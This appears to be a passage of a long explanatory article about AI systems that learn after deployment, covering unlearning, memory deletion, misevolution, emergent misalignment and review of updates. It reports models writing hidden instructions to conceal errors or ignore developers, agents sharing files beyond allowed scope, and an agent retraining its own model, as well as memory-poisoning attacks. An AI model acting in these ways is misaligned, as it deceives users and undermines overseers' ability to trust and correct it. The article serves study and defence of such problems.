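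Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether an agent could still reveal information after the original record was deleted. For each of 200 invented users, they gave one copy of an agent a secret code, added a summary of its records to its memory, and deleted the original record. A second copy went through the same steps without receiving the code. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first copy gave the deleted code in 68% of cases when asked one direct question, while the second copy never did.

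The summary repeated the records word for word, so a high rate is unsurprising. In another test, the memory held only the separate parts of each code, so a program that searched it for the complete code would have found nothing to delete. The rule for joining the parts was public, and three models produced the complete code in 62% to 99% of cases.

The test can also miss a leak. With one answer format, about three quarters of the replies from two of the models contained the code, but both models scored zero for recovery because the scoring program checked the wrong field.

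Customers usually ask for deletion in ordinary language, so the system must also work out what to delete. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, put 135 such requests into long invented conversations. They checked whether each of six memory systems had stored the information, removed it, kept unrelated memories and resisted attempts to extract what it had removed. No system passed all four checks on more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%). The systems either left the information extractable or deleted far more than the user had asked.

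### A record of origins

To delete a note's effects, the harness has to know which texts came from it. Ohrimenko proposes recording, for every reply, which earlier messages were in the context. The set to delete is then

D(m) = m, plus every text written with a member of D(m) in the context

In her example, a user mentions living in Paris in message 1. Replies 2, 4 and 8 had that message in their context, so deleting the message also deletes those replies. Reply 6 had only an unrelated question in its context and can stay. The rule also applies to summaries of summaries, no matter how many steps separate them from the original.

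This can delete a text that message 1 never influenced, because a message can be in the context without affecting what the model writes. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, tested whether a narrower record would be enough. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B summarize the conversations and extract facts from them. They then deleted the messages containing the secrets and searched all the remaining files for those secrets, using any encryption keys the system still held.

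| Method of deletion | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate encryption key for each item | 67 |
| Linked keys, recording the three most similar items as origins | 13 |
| Linked keys, recording the whole context as origins | 0 |

With linked keys, the system computes each summary's key from the keys of its source texts. Destroying one message's key makes everything derived from that message unreadable, including copies in backups, without anyone having to find them. The narrower record protected the codes themselves but still revealed the subject of 13 secrets, and in the customer's case even the word "operation" would reveal too much.

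The broad record is expensive. If users delete a random share p of all messages, a memory written from f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

When users delete 1% of messages, a memory based on four messages has a 4% chance of being lost, while one based on 100 messages has a 63% chance. In the experiment, summaries of whole sessions each drew on about 180 messages, including those behind earlier summaries, and deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73.0% of the memories. When notes were written from only four messages at a time, 3.8% were lost.

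The harness can also recreate the lost memories from the remaining messages. In the tests with whole-session summaries, this restored answer quality to its original level. At the shop, if the harness had drawn the lesson about promises from a month of conversations, one customer's request might delete it, but the other conversations would usually be enough to recreate it.

Rebuilding a derived item is harder when it depended closely on the deleted information. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) first takes every affected item out of use, then rebuilds what it can and returns only the items that pass a check. On one benchmark of tool use, it restored 22.4% of the repairable items after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction, which supplies a new fact to rebuild from. On a second benchmark, the figures were 5.1% and 33.1%.

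In the same study, six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items in use. The new method left none, but only because the researchers gave it a complete record of where each item came from. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that summarizing a system's history may destroy the links a deletion would need to follow. The shop would therefore have to start the record before its first summary. Deletion based on the record would still miss copies that have left the system, and any other conversation in which the customer mentioned the same operation.

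### Restoring earlier weights

The most dependable way to remove a lesson from a model's weights is to restore a checkpoint, a copy saved before the model learned it. Suppose the shop has trained its model 40 times and finds that update 12 taught the 60-day refund period. Restoring the checkpoint from just before update 12 removes the lesson, but also the 28 later updates. The owners can accept that loss or repeat those 28 updates. If each takes an hour to train and two hours to test (invented figures), repeating them takes 84 hours.

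They also need to have kept the checkpoint. A model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so saving it after each of 40 updates takes about 640 GB. Saving only every tenth version takes much less space, but the shop would have to restart from update 10 and repeat update 11.

Subtracting update 12 from the current weights seems to need less computation, but it can cause new errors because later updates build on update 12. The three-weight assistant from earlier answers refund questions with s + r days and guarantee questions with s + g. Suppose s = 22, r = −8 and g = 8, so the answers are correctly 14 and 30. A bad lesson then adds 10 to both s and r, which raises the refund answer to 34 and the guarantee answer to 40. A later update repairs the guarantee answer by taking 5 from both s and g. If the shop now subtracts the bad lesson, the assistant answers 9 days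 for refunds and 20 for the guarantee, because the repair still offsets an error that is no longer there.

*Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in larger networks. Undoing the latest task is simple, but resetting weights from an earlier task harms performance on later tasks that share them. The paper's method therefore retrains the affected weights briefly on stored examples. Separate adapters are easier to remove, although an adapter trained while another was active may also depend on it.

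Repeating the later updates can also bring the lesson back. If update 20 used answers the assistant had written, some may contain the 60-day period. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that nearly all unlearning research assumes that the data a developer keeps don't depend on the data it removes. A model that learns from its own conversations easily breaks this assumption, so the record of origins has to cover training examples as well as notes.

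### Exact unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. It is exact if the result is what training without that material would have produced. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) achieves this by repeating the training from a checkpoint without the records to be forgotten. The result is exact only if the developer logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during the original training, and uses the same software and type of hardware for the repeat.

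In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to remove a training record with less retraining. Their method, SISA, divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between the models. The system combines the models' outputs to answer a question. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves the model before training on each new slice. To remove a record, the developer restores only that shard's model to the last save before the record was added, then retrains it from there without the record.

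With ten shards, each model accounts for a tenth of the training, and the developer has to repeat half of that on average, or 5% of the total. But *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) calculates that answering a question takes ten times as much computation, because the question goes through all ten models. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes such methods as rarely practical for modern language models because of the storage and special training they require.

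Sharding adapters instead of whole models takes less computation. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) describes a version for recommendation systems that retrains only the adapters containing the forgotten data, but says this version generalises poorly and works badly on large datasets. The shop could at least keep personal conversations in a few small adapters. It couldn't use any of these methods to remove something the developer had put into the original model.

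### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods start from the finished model and try to reach a similar result with much less training. One approach reverses the usual gradient. Training then minimises

L_keep(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

L_keep is the loss on material the model should retain, and L_forget is the loss on material it should forget. Because L_forget is subtracted, each step makes the answers to be forgotten less likely, while L_keep protects the rest. L_forget has no upper limit, so a large λ or too many steps can damage the model.

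Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or disturb the numbers it computes internally when it processes the unwanted material. All of them can stop the assistant from saying "60 days", but none teaches it to say "14 days". Even perfect unlearning would only restore the answer the model would have given without the bad lesson, which might be the original "30 days".

Unlearning requests also tend to arrive one at a time. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* (2025) warns that the distortions from repeated rounds add up, so its method trains a separate small module for each request. In tests on image models, *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that material a model had forgotten earlier could return during later rounds. An unlearned lesson therefore needs another test after each new request.

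### Removed or only hidden?

Researchers often test unlearning with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They train a model on all the authors, try to remove some of them with an unlearning method, and compare the result with a model trained without them. MUSE is a similar test using books and news articles. *K-Bench* (2026) argues that these tests measure only one kind of output and count unlearning as successful once the information stops appearing there. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) says that TOFU reuses its training questions, which may inflate the scores, so *OpenUnlearning* also tests reworded questions.

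Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked inside 398 publicly available models that eight unlearning methods had produced from TOFU. They asked questions that implied a forgotten author without giving the name, and kept those for which the model didn't give the name either. They then translated the model's internal numbers into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest. The score is

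(A_unlearned − A_reference) / (A_original − A_reference)

where A is the share of questions for which the name appeared internally. Suppose it appears for 60% of questions in the original model, 10% in the reference model and 45% after unlearning. The score is (45 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.7. A score of 1 means that the name is as accessible as before unlearning, and 0 means that it is no more accessible than in a model that never saw the author.

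The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more internal access than the reference. Methods differed widely. For one called NPO the median was zero, while for one that trains the model to say it doesn't know, it was 1.00. A name is less than a whole fact, so the score alone doesn't prove that the model still holds the author's biography. (O'Neill and colleagues' finding that sentences stating a fact can stay probable after the model stops giving it as an answer is similarly indirect.)

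Recovery tests provide stronger evidence. Researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge that unlearning appeared to have removed. Song and colleagues compared versions of two methods that a separate internal test had rated as shallow or deep:

| Method | Answers recovered after shallow unlearning | Answers recovered after deep unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, which reverses the gradient | 80.0% | 2.5% |
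| RMU, which disturbs internal representations | 69.5% | 0.0% |

Approximate unlearning sometimes does more than hide knowledge, but a model's owners can't tell from the method's name whether it has. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that a newer method makes the knowledge harder to recover than three common ones do, though not as hard as retraining does.

Training a model to score well on the internal audit can hide knowledge from the audit without removing it. When Song and colleagues trained models this way, the score improved from 0.67 to 0.55 (lower is better), but the share of answers they could recover rose from 28.3% to 38.7%. An auditor should therefore keep at least one test that the developer hasn't trained against.

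The audit also can't confirm that a particular fact has been deleted. Models with higher scores generally regained their knowledge faster, but the score was no better than chance at predicting which facts would return. The audit could suggest to the customer that the shop's unlearning method is weak, but it couldn't show that the information about her operation is gone from the model.

### What deletion rights require

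Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data in several circumstances, such as when they withdraw consent. *The Right to Be Remembered* (2025), which argues against erasing accurate information from AI systems, acknowledges that this right can apply even when the data are correct, and lists exceptions for freedom of expression and historical research. A separate right to rectification covers corrections.

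The case is clearest for external memory, because a note about the customer's operation is personal data in readable form. Ameur and colleagues argue that the request should also cover what the system inferred from the customer's message. They think destroying linked encryption keys would let an operator show that nobody can read the message or anything derived from it. This is their interpretation of the law, and regulators don't have to accept it.

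Regulators disagree about what the right requires of a trained model. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that the Hamburg and Danish data-protection authorities hold that language models learn statistical relations between tokens and don't store personal data in their weights. On that view, the customer could have her conversation deleted but would have no right to have the weights changed. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", and that organisations must assess whether someone could extract the data by means reasonably likely to be used.

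If the law considers whether data can be extracted, an assistant that declines to mention the operation may still hold personal data, and the recovery tests become legally relevant. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) says that exact unlearning offers the kind of guarantee the law calls for but takes too much computation for large models. It is unsettled whether an approximate method would satisfy the law.

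The shop can avoid much of this uncertainty by removing names, health details and other personal information from conversations before training on them. The model could still learn the lesson about promises, because that lesson doesn't depend on why a customer returned a dress.

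## What goes wrong when changes are not reviewed?

Someone has to notice a bad lesson before it can be undone. The shop would probably notice the 60-day refund period within weeks, because it would be losing money. Other changes can go unnoticed for much longer, because the assistant keeps getting better at the work its owners measure while getting worse at something they don't.

### Learning from ordinary work

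An agent can pick up bad habits even if nobody attacks it or chooses bad examples for it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. In laboratory experiments, they looked for it in four parts of an agent that can change with experience: its memory, weights, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which the harness calls the model).

In one experiment, a coding agent became less likely to refuse harmful requests when it used memory from its earlier work. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model whose weights stayed frozen. It worked on a set of real programming problems for three rounds and condensed its attempts into written strategies. When researchers then asked it for harmful programs, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its context and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful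 program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor produced the program.

Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its past experience without considering whether that experience suited the new request. They compared an agent that had the strategies with one that had no memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether these particular strategies weakened the refusals or whether any long block of programming advice would have done the same.

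In a second experiment, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each had a history of what an agent had done and how people had rated it, followed by a new request. In one example, refunds had earned good ratings, so the agent offered a refund to a customer who hadn't asked for one. In another, the user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models made an unsafe choice in 71.8% of cases on average when they had these histories in memory, and in none when they didn't. GPT-5 was the least affected and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most.

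Because the researchers built a misleading pattern into each history, the 71.8% measures how strongly a biased memory steers an agent, not how often agents acquire one. To see whether an agent could acquire one by itself, they simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. With only ten requests per test, the exact timing is uncertain, but the result suggests that one high rating for an unreasonable refund could be enough to make an agent less safe.

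**Weights.** In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Every model tested became less safe after this training, although the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the collapse in the customer-service simulation. A separate agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising tasks it had failed, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding phishing websites.

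A program called AFlow searched for the workflow, or arrangement of model calls, that solved the most programming problems. The one it selected generates three answers, then uses another call to combine them into one. With this workflow, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the design looks harmless. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even if it was unsafe.

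If each of the three answers is independently a refusal with probability 0.363, all three are refusals with probability 0.363³, or 4.8%, which is close to the measured 5.6%. This makes it more plausible that the model was as likely to refuse as before, and that the workflow discarded a refusal whenever another answer was available.

**Tools.** The researchers also had agents write a small program for one task and reuse it in a second task that involved a security risk. On average, 65.5% of attempts at the second task were unsafe. When agents could adopt software from the internet with malicious code hidden in it, the most careful model rejected it only 7.3% of the time. These tests have no earlier score, so they show that agents store dangerous tools, but not that the agents had become less careful.

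The researchers tried a simple fix for each part. For the memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. For the workflow, they added an instruction to pay attention to safety in the step that combines the answers. For the weights, they added a short round of safety training. The table gives the results in percent.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the fix |
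|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, coding agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory, 40 written cases | Unsafe choices | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |
| Weights, Absolute Zero | Safe answers | Above 62.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

None of these fixes restored the original behaviour. An instruction to check outside software for dangers worked better, raising the best model's refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%, but the model still let nearly a third through.

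### Training that changes more than it should

The Absolute Zero result fits an older finding. In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary collections of instructions and helpful answers. Both models then complied with harmful requests more often, although the examples were not meant to teach this.

Later work by Qi and others found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, which partly explains the problem. When a request is harmful, an answer that starts with "I can't help with that" usually stays safe, but one that starts with "Sure, here is" tends to go on to comply. Fine-tuning on hundreds of answers that all begin helpfully makes the model more likely to start that way on any request. The researchers reduced the damage by penalising changes to the first few tokens during fine-tuning. The shop could cause the same problem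 by training its assistant only on conversations in which staff said yes, so the examples should also include polite refusals.

Training a model on bad examples of one narrow task can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including recommendations that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

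In a comparison version, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. The examples in the first version probably had this effect because they implied that the assistant deceived the people it was meant to help.

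Researchers at OpenAI found support for this reading in 2025 by examining how the model's internal activations changed. Text about morally dubious characters also activates some of the patterns that grew stronger. Artificially strengthening one of these patterns made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's good behavior.

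A more recent explanation is that a general habit of giving bad advice is easier to learn than a habit of giving bad advice only about medicine. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) could teach a model the narrow habit only by adding a penalty for changing its outputs on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the general habit, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. Similarly, training the three-weight assistant on refunds also changed its answer about the price guarantee.

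What a model reads about AI systems may also matter. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares a model trained on articles about well-behaved AI, one trained on articles about misbehaving AI, and a baseline. When choosing between a better and a worse action in fictional scenarios, the model trained on good examples chose the better action most often, followed by the baseline and then the model trained on bad examples. An earlier study by Tice and colleagues reported a larger gap, with about 75% aligned choices after training on good examples and 60% after training on bad ones. Multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real task.

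Misalignment can also grow out of reward hacking. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tests also began to sabotage safety research and feign good intentions in other tests. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise. It still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer spread into broader misconduct. The likely reason is that following permission to cheat implies less about a model's character than cheating against the rules. (Cursor's two cases of reward hacking didn't have reported effects of this kind.)

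These experiments used training data or environments that researchers had chosen. A developer can remove examples that produce bad behavior, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that nobody does this by default when a model learns on the job. The essay compares such a model to people paid by the hour, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. The shop might train its assistant on its most successful salesman's conversations without noticing that he often hides the refund period from customers. It is uncertain whether a few hundred such conversations would affect the assistant's honesty on other subjects, but the shop should test its honesty on those subjects as well as on refunds.

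### Rewarding what people like

The clearest case in a product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says that the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

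Adding a second reward can have this effect even if the first stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that training uses

R = (1 − w) · R_main + w · R_users

where w is the weight given to users' ratings. An honest refusal scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 with users, while an improper promise scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Honest refusal | Improper promise |
|---|---|---|
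| 10% | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Above 30%, training favours the promise. The assistant can therefore become dishonest without any user asking for it, and most users may never notice.

OpenAI did review the update. The results of its usual tests looked good, and in a trial, users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

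The release was complete by 25 April. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block future releases, even when the measurements looked good.

A rollback undoes only the latest change. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post whose author admits to writing it in anger, alleges that the restored version still contributed to users' delusions and suicides. The post doesn't establish how much the model contributed. Similarly, the shop's assistant promised improper refunds before it learned anything from customers' ratings, so undoing that learning wouldn't fix the problem.

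### Lessons that somebody else wrote

The assistant also reads text from people who don't work for the shop, including customers' messages, emails and web pages. An outsider can put a false fact or a hidden instruction in that text, and it becomes a planted memory if the harness saves it. If the harness doesn't record where it came from, the assistant may later treat it as the shop's own policy.

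The delay makes this different from an ordinary attempt to mislead a model. The attacker can write the text in one conversation, and weeks later another customer may get a wrong answer without seeing the text that caused it.

Security researchers have planted memories in products as well as in laboratory systems. Johann Rehberger did this to ChatGPT in 2024 and to Google's Gemini in 2025. These demonstrations show that an attack was possible, but not how often attackers have succeeded. At the shop, the simplest protection is to let only staff change notes about policy, and to store a customer's claim as something the customer said.

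An outsider could also try to influence training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains why this would be harder to detect than a harmful fine-tuning file. A company that offers fine-tuning can examine a customer's whole file at once, but a model that learns continually might receive the same material over many conversations, in pieces that each look harmless. If the model stored its lessons as text, a filter could at least examine them. Nobody has reported an attack of this kind on a commercial model whose weights change in use.

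### Messages to the next instance

An agent on a long task may fill its context before it finishes. The model then writes a summary of the work so far, and a fresh instance continues from that summary. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, includes two reports of models writing unrequested instructions into these summaries.

In the first report, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote instructions during training to hide mistakes from the user. Origo, a Hungarian news site, gives two examples. One instance had to fill in a financial spreadsheet but couldn't find the data. In its summary, it told the next instance to invent plausible numbers and mention the problem only if the user asked. In another task, the sources and labels in a supplier database didn't match, and the model wrote an instruction in its summary not to mention this.

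The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that about 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries were affected, and a much smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's. A long task can involve many summaries. If the affected ones were spread evenly, about a third of tasks with 20 summaries would contain at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰). They more likely cluster in tasks where something has gone wrong. Fewer tasks would then be affected, but the summaries would be least reliable when the user most needs to know about a problem.

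The second report concerns an unreleased research model from the Astra family. The model put instructions unrelated to the task into its summaries, including some to disregard the developer's messages. One summary described a personality independent of companies and governments for the next instance to adopt. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm, and a search of the training data found 27 affected summaries. According to Origo, the next instances apparently ignored some of these instructions, but in another case the next instance obeyed. OpenAI says it has fixed the problem.

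Both reports describe models during development, not in conversations with customers. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* also quotes OpenAI's warning that individual reports don't show how often its models misbehave. The published descriptions don't establish why the concealment arose, but it could have come from the reward. If a grading program gives credit for a complete spreadsheet and can't detect invented figures, training will reinforce everything that led to the spreadsheet, including the instruction in the summary.

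The shop's assistant might hand over a long complaint to a new instance by writing a summary. If the summary included an instruction such as "she has not noticed the improper promise, so don't raise it", that instruction would remain after the original conversation had left the context. Staff could find it by reading the summary, but they couldn't read a cartridge if the harness passed on one instead.

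Instances can also communicate while working. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes models in separate training exercises that used an internal software repository as a message board. They exchanged requests for missing files but never recovered the files. ITPro reports another case in which agents shared files through a public website when their task allowed only local files. Separating the agents' contexts did not isolate them, because they could all write to a place that the others could read.

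An agent may also change the model itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* describes a laboratory test in which an agent asked to correct an application's wrong answers retrained the model behind it and deployed the result. This also replaced the model for future instances of the agent. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that in a further test, the retraining removed a refusal that the researchers had deliberately taught the model.

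The Rio Times covered a mathematics experiment in which a model edited its own weights. The team that ran the experiment asks that a person approve every version a model makes of itself. At the shop, permission to repair the assistant's software shouldn't automatically include permission to retrain the assistant.

### Values revised by reflection

The remaining routes rest mostly on arguments about what more capable agents might do. The first can arise when an agent's goals conflict. For example, the shop's assistant should please customers and also follow the refund policy. If it repeatedly has to choose between them, it might infer a general rule, such as "the policy exists to keep customers happy", and conclude that it can ignore the policy when a customer is upset.

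Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI safety, uses the term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. His human example is someone who starts with ordinary moral beliefs and becomes a utilitarian, caring mainly about total welfare. The simpler value may explain most of the earlier beliefs but lead to appalling conclusions in the cases it doesn't fit.

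*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that capable agents will reflect on their goals for several reasons besides conflict. They may face new situations in which nobody has said what people would want. Changes in their beliefs about the world may also affect what they value. The essay's human example is the philosopher Derek Parfit, who concluded that personal identity is less deep than people suppose and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future while ignoring other people's. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine those values and come to endorse them.

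An agent with a lasting memory could save the conclusions of such reflection, and later instances would start from them. Continual learning matters at this step, which seems technically easy because agents already save other conclusions this way.

It is less clear whether agents would question their main goals. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and a developer might train it not to question its instructions. The essay argues that planning already involves asking whether smaller goals are worth pursuing, and that this habit might spread to larger ones. It acknowledges that several other researchers disagree.

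The misevolution experiments show that a memory can change what an agent does, but the agents there seem to have imitated what had worked before rather than revised their view of what is good. Revised values could also be an improvement. For example, an assistant might conclude that its rule against improper promises is really a rule against misleading customers, and start correcting misleading answers about delivery too.

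### Values that spread between instances

A second argument is that when many instances share a memory, one can write a bad value into it and the others can adopt that value without having had the experience that produced it. A useful lesson about refunds would spread the same way, which is why a company might want a shared memory.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* summarises Alex Mallen's argument that some values would spread more readily than others. An instance that cares about long-term influence has a reason to give future instances the same aim, while one that only wants to finish its current task does not. Over time, the store could therefore fill with values that favour long-term influence, and Mallen argues that most of these are dangerous.

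Whether such a value spreads depends on how many instances read each message and how often they adopt it. As an invented example, suppose that 100 instances read a message, 2% adopt the value, and each adopter writes a similar message that 100 more instances read. The number of new adopters doubles at every step. If only 20 instances read each message, that number falls by 60% at every step and the value soon dies out. A company could therefore slow the spread without making every instance immune, for example by restricting which notes reach the shared store.

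An indirect form of this has already appeared among users of commercial chatbots. Adele Lopez's essay on what she calls parasitic AI describes chatbot personas that encouraged people to post texts online that others could use to bring up the same persona. The personas depended on willing people to spread them. The messages in OpenAI's summaries are closer to direct transmission, but they passed from one instance to the next within a task, and some later instances ignored them. Nobody has yet shown a value spreading widely through a shared memory in a product.

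The main reply to both arguments is to keep updates readable and limited. If an agent stores what it learns as text, people or another model can look for a changed goal and delete it. If the operator also limits how far the agent can move from the version it tested, an unnoticed change can do less harm. But anyone can copy text, so an agent could in principle reproduce its personality by copying a few files, without stealing the model's weights. The essay still describes hidden shared memories as the greater danger.

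Another reply is character training, which teaches a model to hold to certain values across many situations. A developer could repeat a little of it before each release, as part of a daily cycle like Cursor's. The essay expresses cautious optimism that values taught this firmly would survive both reflection and further training. The evidence so far is mixed. A few hundred good examples largely repaired models that narrow fine-tuning had misaligned, but the safety training that Shao and colleagues added after self-training recovered only about three percentage points.

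## How can an update be checked before it takes effect?

A test measures one version of a system. If the shop's assistant avoids improper promises in 99% of test conversations in January, the result applies to the January weights, instructions and memory. By June, the assistant may have an adapter and several hundred new notes, a combination nobody has tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that a test result for a model that keeps learning has a half-life, because every interaction may move the model further from the tested version.

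The article's example is a programming assistant that learns from users who object to its refusals. Most of these users have good reasons for their requests, so the assistant learns to usually give in when someone objects. It refuses less and less, even though nobody attacked it.

The article is about weight changes and treats notes as a smaller problem because an operator can delete them. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues extend the argument to memory in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They argue that an old test result may stop being valid whenever anything the system carries over from experience changes, even if the weights stay the same.

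### Why months of memory are hard to test

In June, testers could test the assistant with a copy of its memory, but in January they can only simulate six months of customers. The assistant's answers affect what customers write next, which affects the notes it stores and therefore its later answers. A small difference in February could lead to a different memory in June, and two shops that start with identical assistants will end up with different ones.

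Pacchiardi and colleagues propose running many copies through long simulated histories, pausing their learning at intervals to test them. Developers could use the results to train a monitor that predicts when a deployed assistant is likely to start behaving badly. They acknowledge that the approach may fail if tiny differences grow quickly, as they do in weather. The simulated copies may also all end up behaving well, in which case the tests would miss a rare history that leads to bad behaviour. The customer-service agent in the study by Shao and colleagues became unsafe only around round 60, so a shorter test would have missed the problem.

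### A review in eight steps

The shop can still review each update before it takes effect. For the lesson about promises, the procedure could be:

1. **Record the experience and its source.** The shop keeps the conversation, what staff did afterwards and the version of the assistant involved. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends also keeping the predicted effects and the test conditions, which makes later failures easier to diagnose.
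2. **Propose the smallest change** that could correct the behaviour.
3. **Test the target behaviour** with new customers and complaints.
4. **Test what should not change**, such as refunds the assistant may grant, the price guarantee and refusals of harmful requests.
5. **Obtain approval in proportion to the risk.** One employee can approve new opening hours, but the owners should approve a change in what the assistant may promise.
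6. **Release the update to a few users.**
7. **Monitor the results.**
8. **Keep a way back** to the previous version.

For the fourth step, *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, the assistant should make the same refund decision whether the customer is calm or in tears. This test remains useful when the refund period changes, because it doesn't depend on the number of days.

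A small release can miss rare errors. Suppose the shop has 100 conversations a day and uses the updated model in 10% of them. If the updated model makes an improper promise in 2% of the conversations it handles, the chance of seeing none in a week's 70 conversations is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%. The shop should therefore keep monitoring after the full release.

| Step | Memory note | Adapter | New weights |
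|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Link the note to its source | Keep the training examples, settings and base version | Keep the training record, or the developer's release notes |
| Smallest change | Write one dated entry with its conditions | Train a small adapter on one lesson | Change the weights only if a note or adapter isn't enough |
| Target test | Test whether the harness finds the note and the model follows it | Test without a reminder in the context | Test with and without the shop's notes |
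| Other tests | Ask questions that might retrieve the note by mistake | Test other subjects, with any other adapters loaded | Repeat all the release tests |
| Approval | A reviewer reads the note | A reviewer checks the examples and results | The owners approve, with outside testing for serious risks |
| Small release | Make the note available in some conversations | Load the adapter in some conversations | Send some conversations to the new model |
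| Monitoring | Count how often the harness finds the note and the model follows it | Track errors and the difference from the base model | Track errors across all subjects |
| Way back | Restore an earlier memory | Load the previous adapter, or none | Keep the old weights and the harness that worked with them |

### Reviewing and restoring notes

An agent may write too many notes for staff to read, so researchers have built programs that check notes before storing them. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) scores each proposed note on explicit criteria, including reliability and whether it repeats something already stored. *MemGuard* (2026) has a model judge whether the task behind a note succeeded, failed or had an uncertain result, and stores this label with the note so that an uncertain lesson has less influence later than a confirmed one.

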